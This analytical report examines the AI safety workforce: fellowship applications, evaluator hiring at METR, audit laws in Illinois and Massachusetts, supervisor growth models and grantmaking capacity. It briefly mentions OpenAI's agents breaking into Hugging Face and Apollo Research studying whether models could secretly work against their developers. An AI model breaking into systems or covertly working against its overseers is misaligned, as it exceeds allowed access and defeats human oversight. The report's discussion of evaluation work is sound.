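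**More capable models.** Language models gave newcomers something to experiment on. Of the 25 technical groups on McAleese's list that started in 2023 or 2024, 15 work on interpretability, the testing of models or the safety of language models. Such research can also be cheap. Kidd said each MATS fellow had $12,000 for computing and most spent far less. A newcomer who can program can finish a small experiment in three months, but finishing a piece of abstract mathematical work in that time is much harder. Of the 2,203 MATS applicants for summer 2026, 1,683 chose the empirical track and 687 chose the theory track.

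Better models also increase concern about AI, so the two explanations are hard to separate. In July 2026 the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board announced that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours gave recent progress in AI as the reason, naming several Claude and GPT models that had improved faster than the manager expected. The manager, who advises thousands of job-seekers, changed their mind because of this progress, and public opinion had little influence.

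Some safety work is now commercial. *AI safety undervalues founders* lists several AI security startups that launched in 2025 with venture capital, including AISLE, Theorem and Lucid Computing. Kidd thought that a junior software engineer at a frontier company might earn around $350,000, and that safety roles would not pay less. Salaries like that give people a reason to apply even if they have no particular fear of AI.

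Commentators disagree about how many entrants are worried about extinction. A critic in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* claimed that half the fellows at the end of a recent MATS programme could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. The post's author thought this was wrong, but agreed that fellows now probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier. Both relied on personal impressions. MATS asks every applicant about motivation, so it could find out by comparing answers across cohorts.

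Concern about AI has created government jobs in the field as well as applicants for them. Britain and the United States both announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, when ministers and company leaders met at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Taxpayers fund the posts, so the institutes could hire without waiting for philanthropists. The European AI Office is a less clear example, because it enforces a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI also date from 2023.

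Public concern probably explains much of the growth in governance work and part of the rise in applications across the field. The evidence that it drove the growth in technical research is weaker, since new groups were appearing almost as fast in 2021 and 2022 as they did afterwards. Concern may still have helped existing groups hire better people from a larger pool, but counts of organisations cannot show that.

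### Where the chain narrows

More people at the start of the chain have not produced a matching number at the end. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd put the growth of MATS applications at 40 to 70% a year and, relying on McAleese's count, the growth of the field at about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants for each job doubles in four years:

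(1.50 ÷ 1.25)⁴ ≈ 2.1.

80,000 Hours' figures show a similar gap. From 2022 to 2024, clicks on its job board rose 123%, while the number of vacancies it published rose 27%. Average clicks per vacancy increased from 100 to 175. Applications for career advice rose 67% over the same period, but the number of calls fell 7%, to 1,317, and by September 2025 the organisation had raised its standard for accepting applicants. The job board drew nearly a million clicks in 2024. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found positions through it that year, but thinks its records could be missing up to two-thirds of such placements.

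The extra interest included some strong candidates. When 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers in 2025, 45 gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from, and the job board accounted for about a fifth of them. The employers also received more weak applications through the board than in 2024. On average they were about as satisfied with it as before, which suggests that the added interest gave them more applications to sort through without making the board less useful.

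People finishing fellowships also face a shortage of jobs. In October 2026 the chief executive of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well, a broader group than McAleese counted. If that workforce grows by 25% in a year, it gains 500 to 750 jobs. The fellowships turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in that time, roughly three to five for every new job.

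The real odds of finding a job are better than that, because some people complete two or three fellowships, others go back to finish a degree, and existing jobs open up when people leave. But training places have clearly grown faster than jobs. Kidd guessed that employers have very high standards and that too few people are founding new organisations.

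## The view that qualified researchers are too few

Some employers have money for more AI safety researchers but say they cannot find people good enough to hire. On this view, the thousands of applicants and the new fellows don't solve the problem, because few can yet do the work these employers need. The best-known example of such an employer is METR, the independent evaluator in Berkeley, California.

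### An evaluator with money to spend

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, named people, not money, as the main limit on AI safety research in an interview Business Insider published in August 2026. The fullest account of the interview is 金融界's Chinese-language article *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Barnes would ideally make METR many times larger and thought it could already raise the money. METR had about 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the lack of people already limited which questions METR could study, especially about how AI models reason internally.

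METR's later fundraising supports Barnes's claim about money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. If METR paid every employee the highest salary it advertises, the yearly cost would be

35 × $503,000 ≈ $17.6 million.

The new commitments would cover that payroll for four years. METR has other costs, but most of its staff presumably earn less than the maximum, and AI companies give it free use of their models.

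METR has still grown slowly. McAleese counted 31 people there in September 2025, and it had about 35 roughly ten months later. Both counts are approximate, but they suggest growth of about 15% a year, compared with perhaps 25% for technical safety research as a whole.

METR has also had few people to spare for its recent projects. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research investigated. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators admitted that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

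In October METR sent six people to work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has tried out risk assessments. A team of six at each of the five would take up 30 of METR's 35 staff. Even six may be too few for one company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

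However, extra staff would not have solved every problem in the OpenAI investigation, because OpenAI gave the investigators only six days on site. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment team and choose which of its employees they may talk to. Hiring more researchers would not free an evaluator from these restrictions.

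### The auditors that new laws would require

New laws could create far more of this work. Several US states and members of Congress want outside organisations to audit frontier AI companies, much as accounting firms audit publicly traded companies. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding version of such a system. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

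Illinois was the first state to require audits. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it obeys the law and has adequate internal controls. Companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor must check that they do. Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after.

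A team auditing a company under the Illinois law would spend much of its time comparing the company's conduct with its written promises. The team would need some technical experts, but people trained in law or ordinary auditing could probably do a good share of the work.

The Massachusetts proposal would need many more technical specialists. It includes a similar yearly check and an independent review, at least every 120 days, of the catastrophic risks from a company's models. Reviewers would judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. They would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing a model. In *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compares the Illinois audit to a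 yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI opposes the proposal, while Anthropic supports it.

The proposal is not yet law. The state Senate passed it on 23 July 2026 as part of an economic development bill (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). In mid-November, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a compromise. The deadline to agree on one and hold a vote is 5 January 2027 (NEPM, *Pre-holiday crunch*, 2026).

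If five companies came under both laws, Illinois would require five audits a year and Massachusetts about 20, because Massachusetts would require one compliance check and at least three risk reviews for each company.

Under one of OpenAI's new agreements, Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A risk review might need a similar number of people. If a company needed a new review of that size every 120 days (about four months), it would keep six people busy all year, and five such companies would need 30.

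Apollo's team will study only whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Reviewers would also have to consider other dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. If a full review took four teams of six, the five companies would need

5 × 4 × 6 = 120 people.

McAleese counted only about 100 people at organisations that test models in 2025, and they already had other work. The calculation is very rough, since later reviews could reuse earlier tests and take less time, or the state could accept smaller teams. But it shows how a law that looks modest relative to the AI industry could strain the organisations that would have to carry it out.

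Other governments may add to the demand. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for auditing organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies.

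The FRONTIER Act would require audits of whether the largest companies' safety practices are good enough, but Irwin thinks the current Congress is unlikely to pass it. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill, under which the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough independent organisations. They evidently expect a shortage of auditors at first.

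People who work on audits disagree about how hard it will be to find staff. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, thinks a concerted effort can solve the problem. Chris Painter, METR's president, expects the field to grow very quickly once there are clear government rules or industry standards. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are still more than a year away, so much of the predicted shortage depends on laws that have not passed or taken effect. The prediction is therefore weaker evidence that people are scarce today than METR's difficulty in hiring.

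### Competing with the companies for staff

Evaluators need people with skills that are also useful for building AI. An older METR job page lists several that would help an applicant, such as making large models run efficiently and setting up complicated systems for many AI agents, along with experience at a frontier company. Anyone with this background can probably get a job developing models, so evaluators must compete with some of the richest employers in the world.

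Salaries explain less of the problem than one might expect. The table compares posts at METR with posts at the companies, using company figures from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

| Post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI safety researcher, 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 a year |
| METR, highest advertised salary, 2026 | $503,000 a year |
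| METR research scientist, 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 a year |
| Anthropic safety fellow, 2026 | $3,850 a week (about $200,000 over a full year) |

METR's highest salary is $58,000 above the top of OpenAI's range, though it may be for a more senior job. Painter told Business Insider that METR pays about as much as the AI companies but cannot give its employees shares, which can be worth a great deal. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and employees who hold its shares gain if that value rises.

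Suppose METR and a company each offer a researcher a $450,000 salary, and the company adds shares worth $300,000 a year (these figures are invented). METR would have to offer $750,000 in cash to match the company. Giving all 35 employees the same increase would add $10.5 million a year to its payroll. Its new funding commitments of $71 million could cover that for more than six years, but only if METR spent the money on nothing else.

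Government institutes are even less able to compete, because they cannot offer shares either and public-sector pay scales limit how much they can raise salaries for one kind of specialist.

### Would higher pay fill the posts?

A critic could say that METR's jobs are unfilled because it doesn't pay enough. A job that no suitable candidate will take for $503,000 might attract several at $800,000. METR could then end its shortage by spending more of the money it has.

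METR has apparently raised its pay. The top of its range went from $365,000 for a research scientist in 2024 to $503,000 for its best-paid advertised post in 2026, a 38% increase. This is consistent with a shortage, but the two figures may be for different jobs, and AI companies may have raised pay by just as much. It is also unclear how much another increase would help the field, since some of the people it attracted might come from other AI safety organisations.

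Evaluators can reply that they need people who care about the work. Someone who joined METR only for the money might leave as soon as a company offered more. Staff must also be willing to publish findings that embarrass companies where they might later want to work.

Painter thought that clear rules on auditing might persuade more company employees to join METR. If so, some qualified people want something other than a higher salary, perhaps confidence that their findings will have consequences. This supports the reply that pay isn't everything, but it also weakens the claim that there are too few qualified researchers, because the difficulty would be getting existing researchers to move.

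People who know frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them and may still own company shares, which can create conflicts of interest. METR doesn't accept donations from frontier companies or their employees, though it accepts computing resources. It tries to reduce these conflicts and discloses those that remain.

Illinois will also have strict rules. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. If an auditing organisation hired a former employee of the company who still held shares, it would probably have to keep them off that company's audits or ask them to sell. Either choice makes some of the best-qualified people harder to use. Higher pay could compensate them for giving up shares, so this reply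 only partly answers the objection about price.

**Bad hires.** An employer may also have good reason to leave a post empty. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate turns out well, *V* the value of a good hire and *C* the harm from a bad one. Hiring the candidate is better than leaving the post empty if

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

If a bad hire does as much harm as a good one does good, the employer should want a better than 50% chance that a candidate will be a good hire. If the harm is three times as large, that chance should be better than 75%.

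A bad hire could well do a lot of harm in a team of 35. A weak researcher takes up the time of experienced colleagues, and one badly mistaken report could make companies and regulators stop trusting the evaluator. But an employer with plenty of money can reduce the risk by offering paid trials or short contracts. The danger of bad hires justifies being selective, but it is a less convincing reason to leave funded posts empty for a long time.

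None of these replies rules out that METR's standards are too high or that it hires too slowly. Its older job page encouraged people to apply even if their background did not seem perfect, so it was at least trying not to miss unusual candidates. But the page doesn't show how many of them METR later rejected or how long it took to decide.

### How much the employers' statements prove

Most of the people who describe this shortage have some stake in the subject. An interview about unfilled, highly paid posts also advertises them. Frazier teaches skills that auditors would need, and Purser works for an organisation that promotes audits. They may still be right, but their statements alone are weak evidence.

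Barnes's statement is more credible than a typical employer's complaint. A company that complains of a labour shortage may want cheaper workers or government help, but the head of a nonprofit who admits that money isn't the main problem gives up a good argument for donations. METR's staff has also grown only slightly despite its funding, which fits what Barnes said.

But METR employs only about 3% of the people McAleese counted, and it may be unusually good at raising money. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that in January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that evaluators' problem is partly money, because nobody has settled who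 will pay for their work.

Better data on hiring could show how common METR's situation is. The 80,000 Hours job board shows how many jobs employers advertise, but not how long they stay open. METR's older page had no application deadline, and METR reviewed applications as they arrived, so an outsider can't tell whether one post was empty for a year or METR filled several posts through the same page.

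Employers could settle much of the argument by publishing how many funded posts they have and when each one opened and was filled. Publishing how many offers they make and why candidates refuse them would help even more. No evaluator appears to publish this information. If METR's preferred candidates usually choose companies that give them shares, higher pay might fill its posts. If METR makes few offers because few applicants pass its tests, it needs better-trained applicants or lower standards.

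## The view that newcomers are plentiful and experienced supervisors are scarce

MATS attributes vacancies like METR's to a shortage of senior researchers rather than the lack of good applicants they seem to suggest. In its view, the field has many talented newcomers but too few people who can choose research questions, work unsupervised and guide others. An employer may then have money and a promising applicant but nobody with time to train them.

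### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. MATS picked their organisations from its own knowledge of the field and tried to cover funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, safety startups and government bodies.

The technical organisations struggled most with supervision. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, and an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its experienced staff. Employers therefore look for people who need very little guidance, and these people are usually already senior.

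Suppose, as an invented example, that a senior researcher has ten hours a week to guide others, and that a newcomer needs five hours and an independent researcher needs one. The senior researcher can then guide two newcomers or ten independent researchers. An employer who expects to find even a few independent researchers has reason to save the hours for them and leave a post open, even when a capable newcomer is ready to take it.

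Scarce supervision also changes how employers judge candidates. A bad hire takes up supervisors' time, which money cannot easily replace, so managers want strong evidence before hiring. They most trust their own experience of working with someone, then the word of a colleague whose standards they know. Ordinary academic references count for little because, in the words of the MATS write-up, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a good paper with several authors doesn't show who had the ideas or how much help each person needed. Fellowships are useful to employers partly because a known researcher watches each fellow work for months.

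MATS's selection records are consistent with this. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, but only 7.2% of the rest. Many of the rest dropped out before they named any referee, which exaggerates the difference. Among empirical-track applicants whom mentors could consider, having such a referee only weakly predicted being ranked. Using it to guess which of two applicants the mentors had ranked would give the right answer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

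MATS calls its interview findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It doesn't report how many of the 23 interviewees named supervision as their main problem, or how many juniors they thought one senior researcher could guide. It also held fewer interviews about governance, where employers complained instead that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works and can learn it only by working there. The claim about supervisors is therefore mostly about technical research.

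MATS raises money to train junior researchers, so it gains little by reporting that the field has plenty of them, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions that BlueDot's research also pointed to a need for senior people.

### Three types of researcher

MATS had asked similar questions before. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, published in May 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a pseudonym) summarised 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. They described three types of researcher:

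- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. The main example was Ethan Perez of Anthropic.
- **Connectors** find new lines of research by linking theories about AI risk to experiments that someone can run. Examples were Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing people and projects.

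What employers wanted depended on their size:

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The smallest organisations were usually short of money, and their founders could manage staff themselves. Organisations had a strong need for amplifiers once they reached around 20 staff. Few employers wanted another connector, because most small groups exist to pursue the ideas of the connector who founded them. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because the interviews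 could show what would help current teams but not whether the field needs new teams.

The 2024 study began as a check on the popular claim that a lack of research leaders was holding the field back. The interviewers found that this was true mainly of medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to work with people often mattered more than original ideas. Some employers looking for a manager with good research judgement had noticed that people with strong visions of their own were often bad at compromise.

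A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the team's most important hire at the time and that a shortage of them would probably limit its growth. In the same discussion, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten iterators. If the team could not have taken on those people otherwise, the manager is responsible for about half of their output, which equals the output of two and a half to five employees.

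Teichman thought in 2026 that the three types still applied, though MATS had not formally checked its earlier predictions. Employers still mostly want iterators, but they want them to have better "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

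### How fast the number of supervisors can grow

In an Effective Altruism Forum comment about MATS, Kidd argued that training a researcher takes a long time, has a high drop-out rate and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors. Some of what mentors teach is hard to write down. The number of supervisors therefore limits how many new supervisors the field can train.

A simple model gives an idea of the speed. Suppose each supervisor trains *k* juniors at a time and the training takes *T* years. A share *r* of those juniors become supervisors, and a share *d* of existing supervisors leave each year. Each supervisor finishes training *k*/*T* juniors a year, so the number of supervisors grows at the rate

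*g* = *kr*/*T* − *d*.

If each supervisor trains two juniors for four years, 30% of the juniors become supervisors and 5% of supervisors leave each year, then

*g* = (2 × 0.3)/4 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10% a year.

At that rate the number of supervisors doubles in about seven years. If each supervisor has three juniors and half of them become supervisors, the number grows 32.5% a year and doubles in about two years. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI safety. The table changes them one at a time.

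| Change from the first example | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6.9 |
| Half as many supervisors leave (*d* = 0.025) | 12.5% | 5.5 |
| Training takes three years (*T* = 3) | 15% | 4.6 |
| Three juniors each (*k* = 3) | 17.5% | 4.0 |
| Half of juniors become supervisors (*r* = 0.5) | 20% | 3.5 |
| Three juniors each, and half become supervisors | 32.5% | 2.1 |

The formula overestimates fast growth because it assumes that a quarter of juniors finish training every year, whereas in a fast-growing field most juniors started recently. If everyone trains for exactly four years, growth falls from 10% to about 8% in the first example and from 32.5% to about 20% in the last.

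The inputs also affect one another. If a supervisor takes on a third junior and each junior learns less as a result, the share who become supervisors might fall from 30% to 20%. The supervisor would still produce an average of 0.6 new supervisors (3 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.3). The field would have more assistants but no more people able to lead them, which is roughly the situation MATS's interviewees described.

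Technical research has grown by perhaps 25% a year since 2022. If each supervisor has two juniors and the other inputs are the same as in the first example, 60% of juniors would have to become supervisors for the number of supervisors to keep up. If the true share is lower, supervisors have taken on more people, the field has recruited senior people from outside, or much of its research gets less guidance than it used to.

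Field-builders can influence most of these quantities. Research managers can help each supervisor guide more people, and better selection and practice at leading projects can raise the share of juniors who go on to supervise. Good teaching may shorten training, though research judgement probably takes years to develop under any curriculum. Field-builders have the least control over departures, especially to AI companies that offer equity.

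### Signs of spare capacity

MATS has more people applying to be mentors than it can use. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for about 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for 80. The next summer, 115 people applied to be mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that mentor applications were growing 2.2 times a year and fellow applications 1.8 times, but later estimated about 1.5 times for mentors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to Kidd's comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

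These figures weaken the claim that no one has time to supervise, but not everyone willing to mentor is good at it. Twelve outside advisers rated the 87 applicants to mentor out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research subjects. Some accepted mentors then wanted fewer fellows than MATS offered them. Even after using its waiting list, MATS filled only 77 of the 80 places, so there were not many more mentors who met its standard than it needed.

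Mentoring a MATS fellow is a smaller commitment than supervising an employee. It lasts about three months, MATS finds the fellow and provides support, and the mentor can decline to continue. Even so, the would-be mentors asked for an average of 2.6 fellows each. Some senior people evidently have time for juniors whom their own employers aren't hiring, perhaps because those employers lack money or permission to grow.

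Some large, established organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to take on more people but that internal limits on headcount prevented them. AI companies also give many of the jobs that involve building safety measures into products to engineers who already work there and know the code. More supervisors would not open either kind of post to a new fellow.

Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution suggests that one manager at an AI company can supervise many people. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 direct reports and that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. That team was tripling in size every year, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. No apprenticeship that takes years could support such growth, so these employers must be hiring people who can already work with little help. Kidd also thought this was why newcomers struggle to get hired,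 because a manager with 18 reports needs the next hire to start leading others soon. When an experienced researcher moves from a nonprofit to such a team, the company gains a supervisor without increasing the number in the field.

Another survey gives the theory less support. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises 80,000 Hours' survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. The people they found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Senior researchers are not on the list. The article is only a short summary for job-seekers, and the survey covered more than technical research, so this doesn't refute MATS. But if a lack of research supervisors were the main problem at most organisations, their leaders would probably have mentioned it.

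### Sharing the work with research managers

A research manager helps researchers plan and finish projects without necessarily leading the science. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, calls the lack of such people a substantial bottleneck. Two accounts of the job at MATS show how much of a supervisor's work research managers can take over. *About my Job* lists project planning, weekly goals, checks on well-being, career advice and comments on drafts, as well as "pseudo-mentorship", which means advising on the research direction and on which experiments to run. But *Advice for budding research managers* prefers the term "research coach", because most of the job is one-to-one support for fellows.

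Suppose two of the five hours of supervision a newcomer needs each week go to planning, writing and personal difficulties. If a research manager takes over those two hours, a supervisor with ten hours a week can guide three newcomers instead of two. In the growth model, that change alone raises annual growth from 10% to 17.5%, provided the newcomers still learn as much.

One research manager can assist several supervisors. At MATS, a senior research manager leads three or four others, and the MATS document *Senior Research Manager* says such a team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. That is about 7 to 16 fellows per manager.

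There is little evidence of how much the support is worth. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS asked fellows how large a grant they would have accepted instead of their one-to-one support meetings. The average answer was $3,705, but the median was $750, and one fellow said $40,000. Most respondents apparently found the meetings mildly useful, while a few found them extremely valuable. The question did not measure the time mentors saved, the benefit that matters most here.

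People disagree about how hard research managers are to find. 80,000 Hours thinks that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. yams and colleagues found that people with an amplifier's skills are common outside AI safety and that organisations often hire them with little background in the field. On Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd called them the low-hanging fruit of field-building. But Kidd also told *The Cognitive Revolution* that they are very hard to hire, because employers want someone who is both an excellent people manager and an experienced researcher.

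Employers could stop requiring one person to both lead research and manage people. Google, according to Kidd, gives these roles to different employees, and MATS tries to do the same with its mentors and research managers. An employer that does this can recruit from a far larger pool, but it still has to persuade people to take the management post, since those who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. If managers with the right skills are common elsewhere, much of this shortage comes from how employers define and advertise the job, and they could reduce it within months.

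### Hiring experienced people from other fields

In the growth model, the field trains all its own supervisors, but it can also recruit people who already know how to lead research. A physicist or machine-learning professor, for example, can choose a manageable question and guide a student, but would still need to learn about AI safety. If there were 200 supervisors and 20 more arrived from outside each year, they would add ten percentage points to growth in the first year.

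The time needed to learn AI safety depends on the work. The 2024 interviews suggested that experienced iterators from outside the field may need six months or more. They also suggested that hiring connectors from outside is nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by practising with others who already do it. For generalist jobs, several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a senior professional could learn enough in weeks. A reader doubted that weeks would be enough without a great deal of individual mentoring. But even six months is much shorter than four years of training.

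*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* names several organisations that advise experienced professionals on moving into the field, including Successif and High Impact Professionals, but finds nothing for them on the scale of the university groups for students. A few research programmes have begun to recruit experienced professionals. PIBBSS and Iliad, for example, designed a joint residency mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and PIBBSS also invited applications from others with substantial experience in their own fields.

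In August 2026 MATS announced a larger residency, lasting 6 to 24 months. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for people such as machine-learning professors, policy researchers and senior industry researchers who want to move into AI safety. The other two are for people developing their own research agendas or founding organisations. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* lists pay of $155,000 to $285,000 a year. It describes the advisers as a resource, not as supervisors, so the residency uses relatively little of senior people's time per resident.

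The residency will take at most 30 people a year. If ten of them became supervisors each year, which is a guess, a field with 200 supervisors would grow five percentage points faster, half as much again as in the first example. At the middle of the pay range, 30 residents staying a year would cost $6.6 million in salaries, or $660,000 for each new supervisor. That may be good value if each new supervisor guides several juniors. Some senior industry researchers would also have to accept a large pay cut. The programme has no results yet because the first residents start in early 2027.

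### Finding the juniors who need least help

The people MATS interviewed also suggested ways to use existing supervisors better. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer before hiring them, because a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted shorter trials of about four weeks, purely for hiring. Employers could then test four or five times as many people, though the candidates would produce less research. A short trial suits an employer who wants to know whether someone fits an existing team, but it is much less likely to show whether that person could eventually lead a team.

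Another proposal was for mentors to give every departing fellow a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would give junior researchers something closer to a trusted colleague's endorsement, even when applying to employers they had never met.

Some evidence suggests that employers need to see people work to judge who will do best. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from application forms explained only about 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in how mentors later rated fellows in three cohorts, with 55 to 67 people in each analysis. These fellows had already passed a demanding selection, so the same information would probably predict more among applicants as a whole.

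A mentor's rating of a fellow may not predict whether that fellow will become a good supervisor. To find out, MATS would have to compare its old ratings with what the fellows were doing several years later, including whether they were guiding others. Trials and evaluations also take up senior researchers' time, so they ease the shortage only if they save more of that time later than they use at the start.

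## The view that founders, managers and grantmakers limit growth

Training more supervisors would not by itself create posts for the people they supervise. A research post at a nonprofit usually also depends on someone to found or enlarge the organisation, a grantmaker to recommend funding, and managers to arrange hiring and payroll. Ryan Kidd, now chief executive of MATS, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the supply of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits growth, and that this has produced "a highly elite set of programs and job market".

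Suppose, as an invented example, that one grantmaker can investigate 20 proposals a year, that a quarter of them deserve funding, and that each successful proposal pays for five researchers. The grantmaker's work then creates

20 × ¼ × 5 = 25 posts a year.

Training another hundred researchers would not change the number of posts, though better researchers might fill them. A second grantmaker would add 25 more posts if there were another 20 proposals of the same quality. Companies and governments can create posts without a grantmaker, so the argument applies mainly to nonprofits and independent researchers.

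### How much difference grantmakers make

Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving for the Astralis Foundation, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, these grantmakers distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives staff numbers for 11 funders, totaling 109 people, including 70 at Coefficient Giving and 13 at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The bulletin seems to include everyone at a funder who works on AI safety, while Hazell counted only people who investigate and recommend grants, so both figures can be right.

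The main evidence that more grantmakers would help comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. It made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). The team tripled its staff in the year or so after Jake Mendel joined, though it still had only three people investigating grants. It judged that the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same.

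If the team had already funded all the best projects in 2024, the extra money in 2025 should have gone to weaker ones and lowered the average quality. In the invented example, three grantmakers investigate 60 proposals instead of 20 and fund 15 projects as good as the original five. That can happen only if good projects had gone unevaluated or the new staff brought in more of them.

Mendel spends most of the working week trying to attract better proposals by writing calls for applications, suggesting research topics to promising people and encouraging applicants to plan something bigger. Jason Gross, for instance, asked for $10,000 for computing in one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a more ambitious project. They founded Theorem, a startup that works on proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and later raised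 money from investors. They told Mendel that they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants, and did so before most of the 2025 projects could have produced results. Mendel reported the rating in a post that advertised jobs on the team. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of extra staff. There were probably more good applicants in 2025 than in 2024, and a foundation that decides to spend more will both hire grantmakers and make more grants.

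The foundation's other AI work grew more slowly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building together. If those totals include all of the technical team's grants, the rest rose 65%, from about $128 million to $211 million, while the technical team's grants rose 250%. Without staff numbers for the other teams, we cannot tell whether their grants also grew in proportion to their staff.

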